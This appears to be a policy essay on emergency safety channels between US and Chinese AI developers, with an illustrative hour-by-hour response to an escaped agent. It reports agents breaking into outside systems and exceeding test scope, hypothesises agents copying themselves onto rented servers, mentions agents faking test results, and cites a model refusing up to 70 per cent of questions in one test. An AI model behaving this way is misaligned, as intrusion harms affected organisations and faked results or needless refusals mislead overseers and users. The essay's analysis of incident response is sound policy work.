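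Training exercises for measuring a model's worst-case hacking ability are unsuitable for a direct safety channel, because anyone who receives them can use them to build a much better hacking model, and sharing them doesn't make the version on sale any safer.

The test is hardest to apply to techniques that improve both safety and the product. Suppose a laboratory learns how to stop programming agents from faking their test results. Everyone would be safer if DeepSeek's agents stopped cheating too, but customers would also find them more useful. Sharing the method might benefit the public but lose the inventing company sales, and Sheehan's ratio doesn't settle which should count for more.

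### An escaped agent, hour by hour

AI agents from both Western and Chinese companies have already acted outside their intended limits. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, that Anthropic's models compromised three organisations in July, and that Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 later went beyond the intended scope of their tests.

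Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, when it is 6 p.m. in Beijing, engineers in San Francisco find their agents running commands on a Chinese electricity company's servers. The timings below are illustrative.

| Hours after discovery | Whom the laboratory can contact | What it may say | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Its own security team and cloud provider | Whatever helps them stop the agents | Head of security |
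| 1 to 2 | The electricity company, or China's cybersecurity emergency team | That this is an accident, when it began and which addresses to block | Senior executive and company lawyer; probably no licence |
| 2 to 3 | CAISI | The full technical account | Senior executive |
| 3 to 6 | Beijing, through the US government | The basic facts, and that no official ordered the intrusion | US officials, not publicly identified |
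| 6 to 12 | Any Chinese cloud company whose machines the agents have reached | Which machines to isolate, and how to recognise the agents | Export lawyer |
| 12 to 24 | The electricity company's engineers | In general terms, how the agents got in | Export lawyer; attack code may need a licence |

The laboratory should tell the electricity company before it tells Beijing, because the company's staff can disconnect the servers. Public registers list a contact for each block of internet addresses, so the laboratory can find an email address within minutes. Convincing the company that the email is real is harder, because a request from an unknown American firm to change network settings looks like a phishing attempt. If the two sides had exchanged contacts and digital signatures in advance, the recipient could verify the email at once.

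The strongest practical reason for contact between AI developers in particular is that one may need to ask a cloud company to shut down a machine. Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Baidu all rent out servers as well as training models. If the agents had copied themselves onto a machine rented from Alibaba in Hangzhou, Alibaba's staff could have switched it off, but OpenAI's engineers could not.

The laboratory's lawyers might hold up the first message for hours, since it admits to an intrusion. They could approve a short template in advance, with blanks for the time, the addresses and a telephone number.

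The Chinese engineers could probably send back their server logs, but not the details of any undisclosed flaw the agents had used in another company's software. Those details might be what the laboratory needs most to find the remaining agents.

If the governments had to fall back on the military telephone link and someone requested a call at the moment of discovery, the 48-hour notice period would end at 2 a.m. on Monday in San Francisco.

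If the roles were reversed, Moonshot could find an American company's contact just as quickly. Its engineers would have more trouble getting permission, because it is unclear which Chinese agency could grant it.

### Leaks, false alarms and spying

Critics of such exchanges worry that safety information will help the other side build stronger models. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) proposes that the two sides discuss how to organise a red team, but not share specialist biological knowledge or the prompts that extract sensitive data. Singer also wants the US government to consult developers before the talks, so that officials don't accidentally reveal a trade secret. Incident notices carry much less of this risk than test methods do, because the recipient mainly needs times and addresses.

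False alarms are a more serious problem for an emergency line. According to an EconoTimes summary of his argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Too many trivial alerts would also be dangerous, because staff would stop reading them. The companies could reduce both problems by labelling first reports as unconfirmed and promising a correction within a few hours. A false alarm withdrawn that quickly does much less harm than an unexplained intrusion.

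Either side could also use the channel to gather intelligence. Former US officials have presented this as a benefit, telling the South China Morning Post that safety talks offer Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A Chinese engineer who took part might have to explain those remarks to Chinese security officials. Fixed forms would help by keeping exchanges on the subject. But some intelligence gathering is unavoidable, and Sheehan's approach partly relies on it, since each side is supposed to learn how seriously the other takes the risks.

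### Safety in exchange for chips

China could demand looser chip controls in exchange for cooperation. Singer says that at the 2024 Geneva meeting, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy specialists who wanted to discuss export controls. He and Sheehan both reject trading "chips for safety". Sheehan argues that a government that improves safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly, and he would walk away if Chinese officials wanted only that trade.

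Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported that the United States kept chip controls out of the September talks. But Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry placed the AI dialogue under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultations. That makes it easier to link chip controls to the dialogue later. Chinese state television had also called for separating real security threats from mere technological competition. Beijing sees the chip controls as competition, so it has a reason to resist a safety agenda that leaves them untouched.

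One argument for a company channel is that Anthropic can't offer DeepSeek an export licence, so neither company has anything to bargain with on chips. A government might still order its companies to stop talking during a dispute. China suspended even its climate talks with the United States after the US House Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan in 2022, as a former US diplomat recalled in ChinaTalk. A published safety contact might survive such a dispute better than scheduled meetings, because officials would have less to cancel.

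### Competition law and the American laboratories

American competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and China's Anti-Monopoly Law can apply to agreements made abroad if they restrict competition in China. The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. In 2014 the US competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break the law. A notice about an escaped agent seems similar. An agreement between OpenAI and Alibaba to hold back their next models for three months would look much more like a cartel limiting supply, even if both companies sincerely feared the models.

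On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. US regulators were already signalling scepticism about granting AI companies one, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lehane may be right that companies can share warnings without a waiver, but an agreement on the pace of development would be legally riskier without one.

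In mid-2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also each ran its own safety tests on several of the other's publicly available models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, apparently to avoid making mistakes.

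In late July, before the findings came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, but promised to keep access open for safety testing. Although the two companies answer to the same government and some of their staff used to work together, they needed an exception to keep testing each other's models, and Anthropic has not offered Chinese laboratories one.
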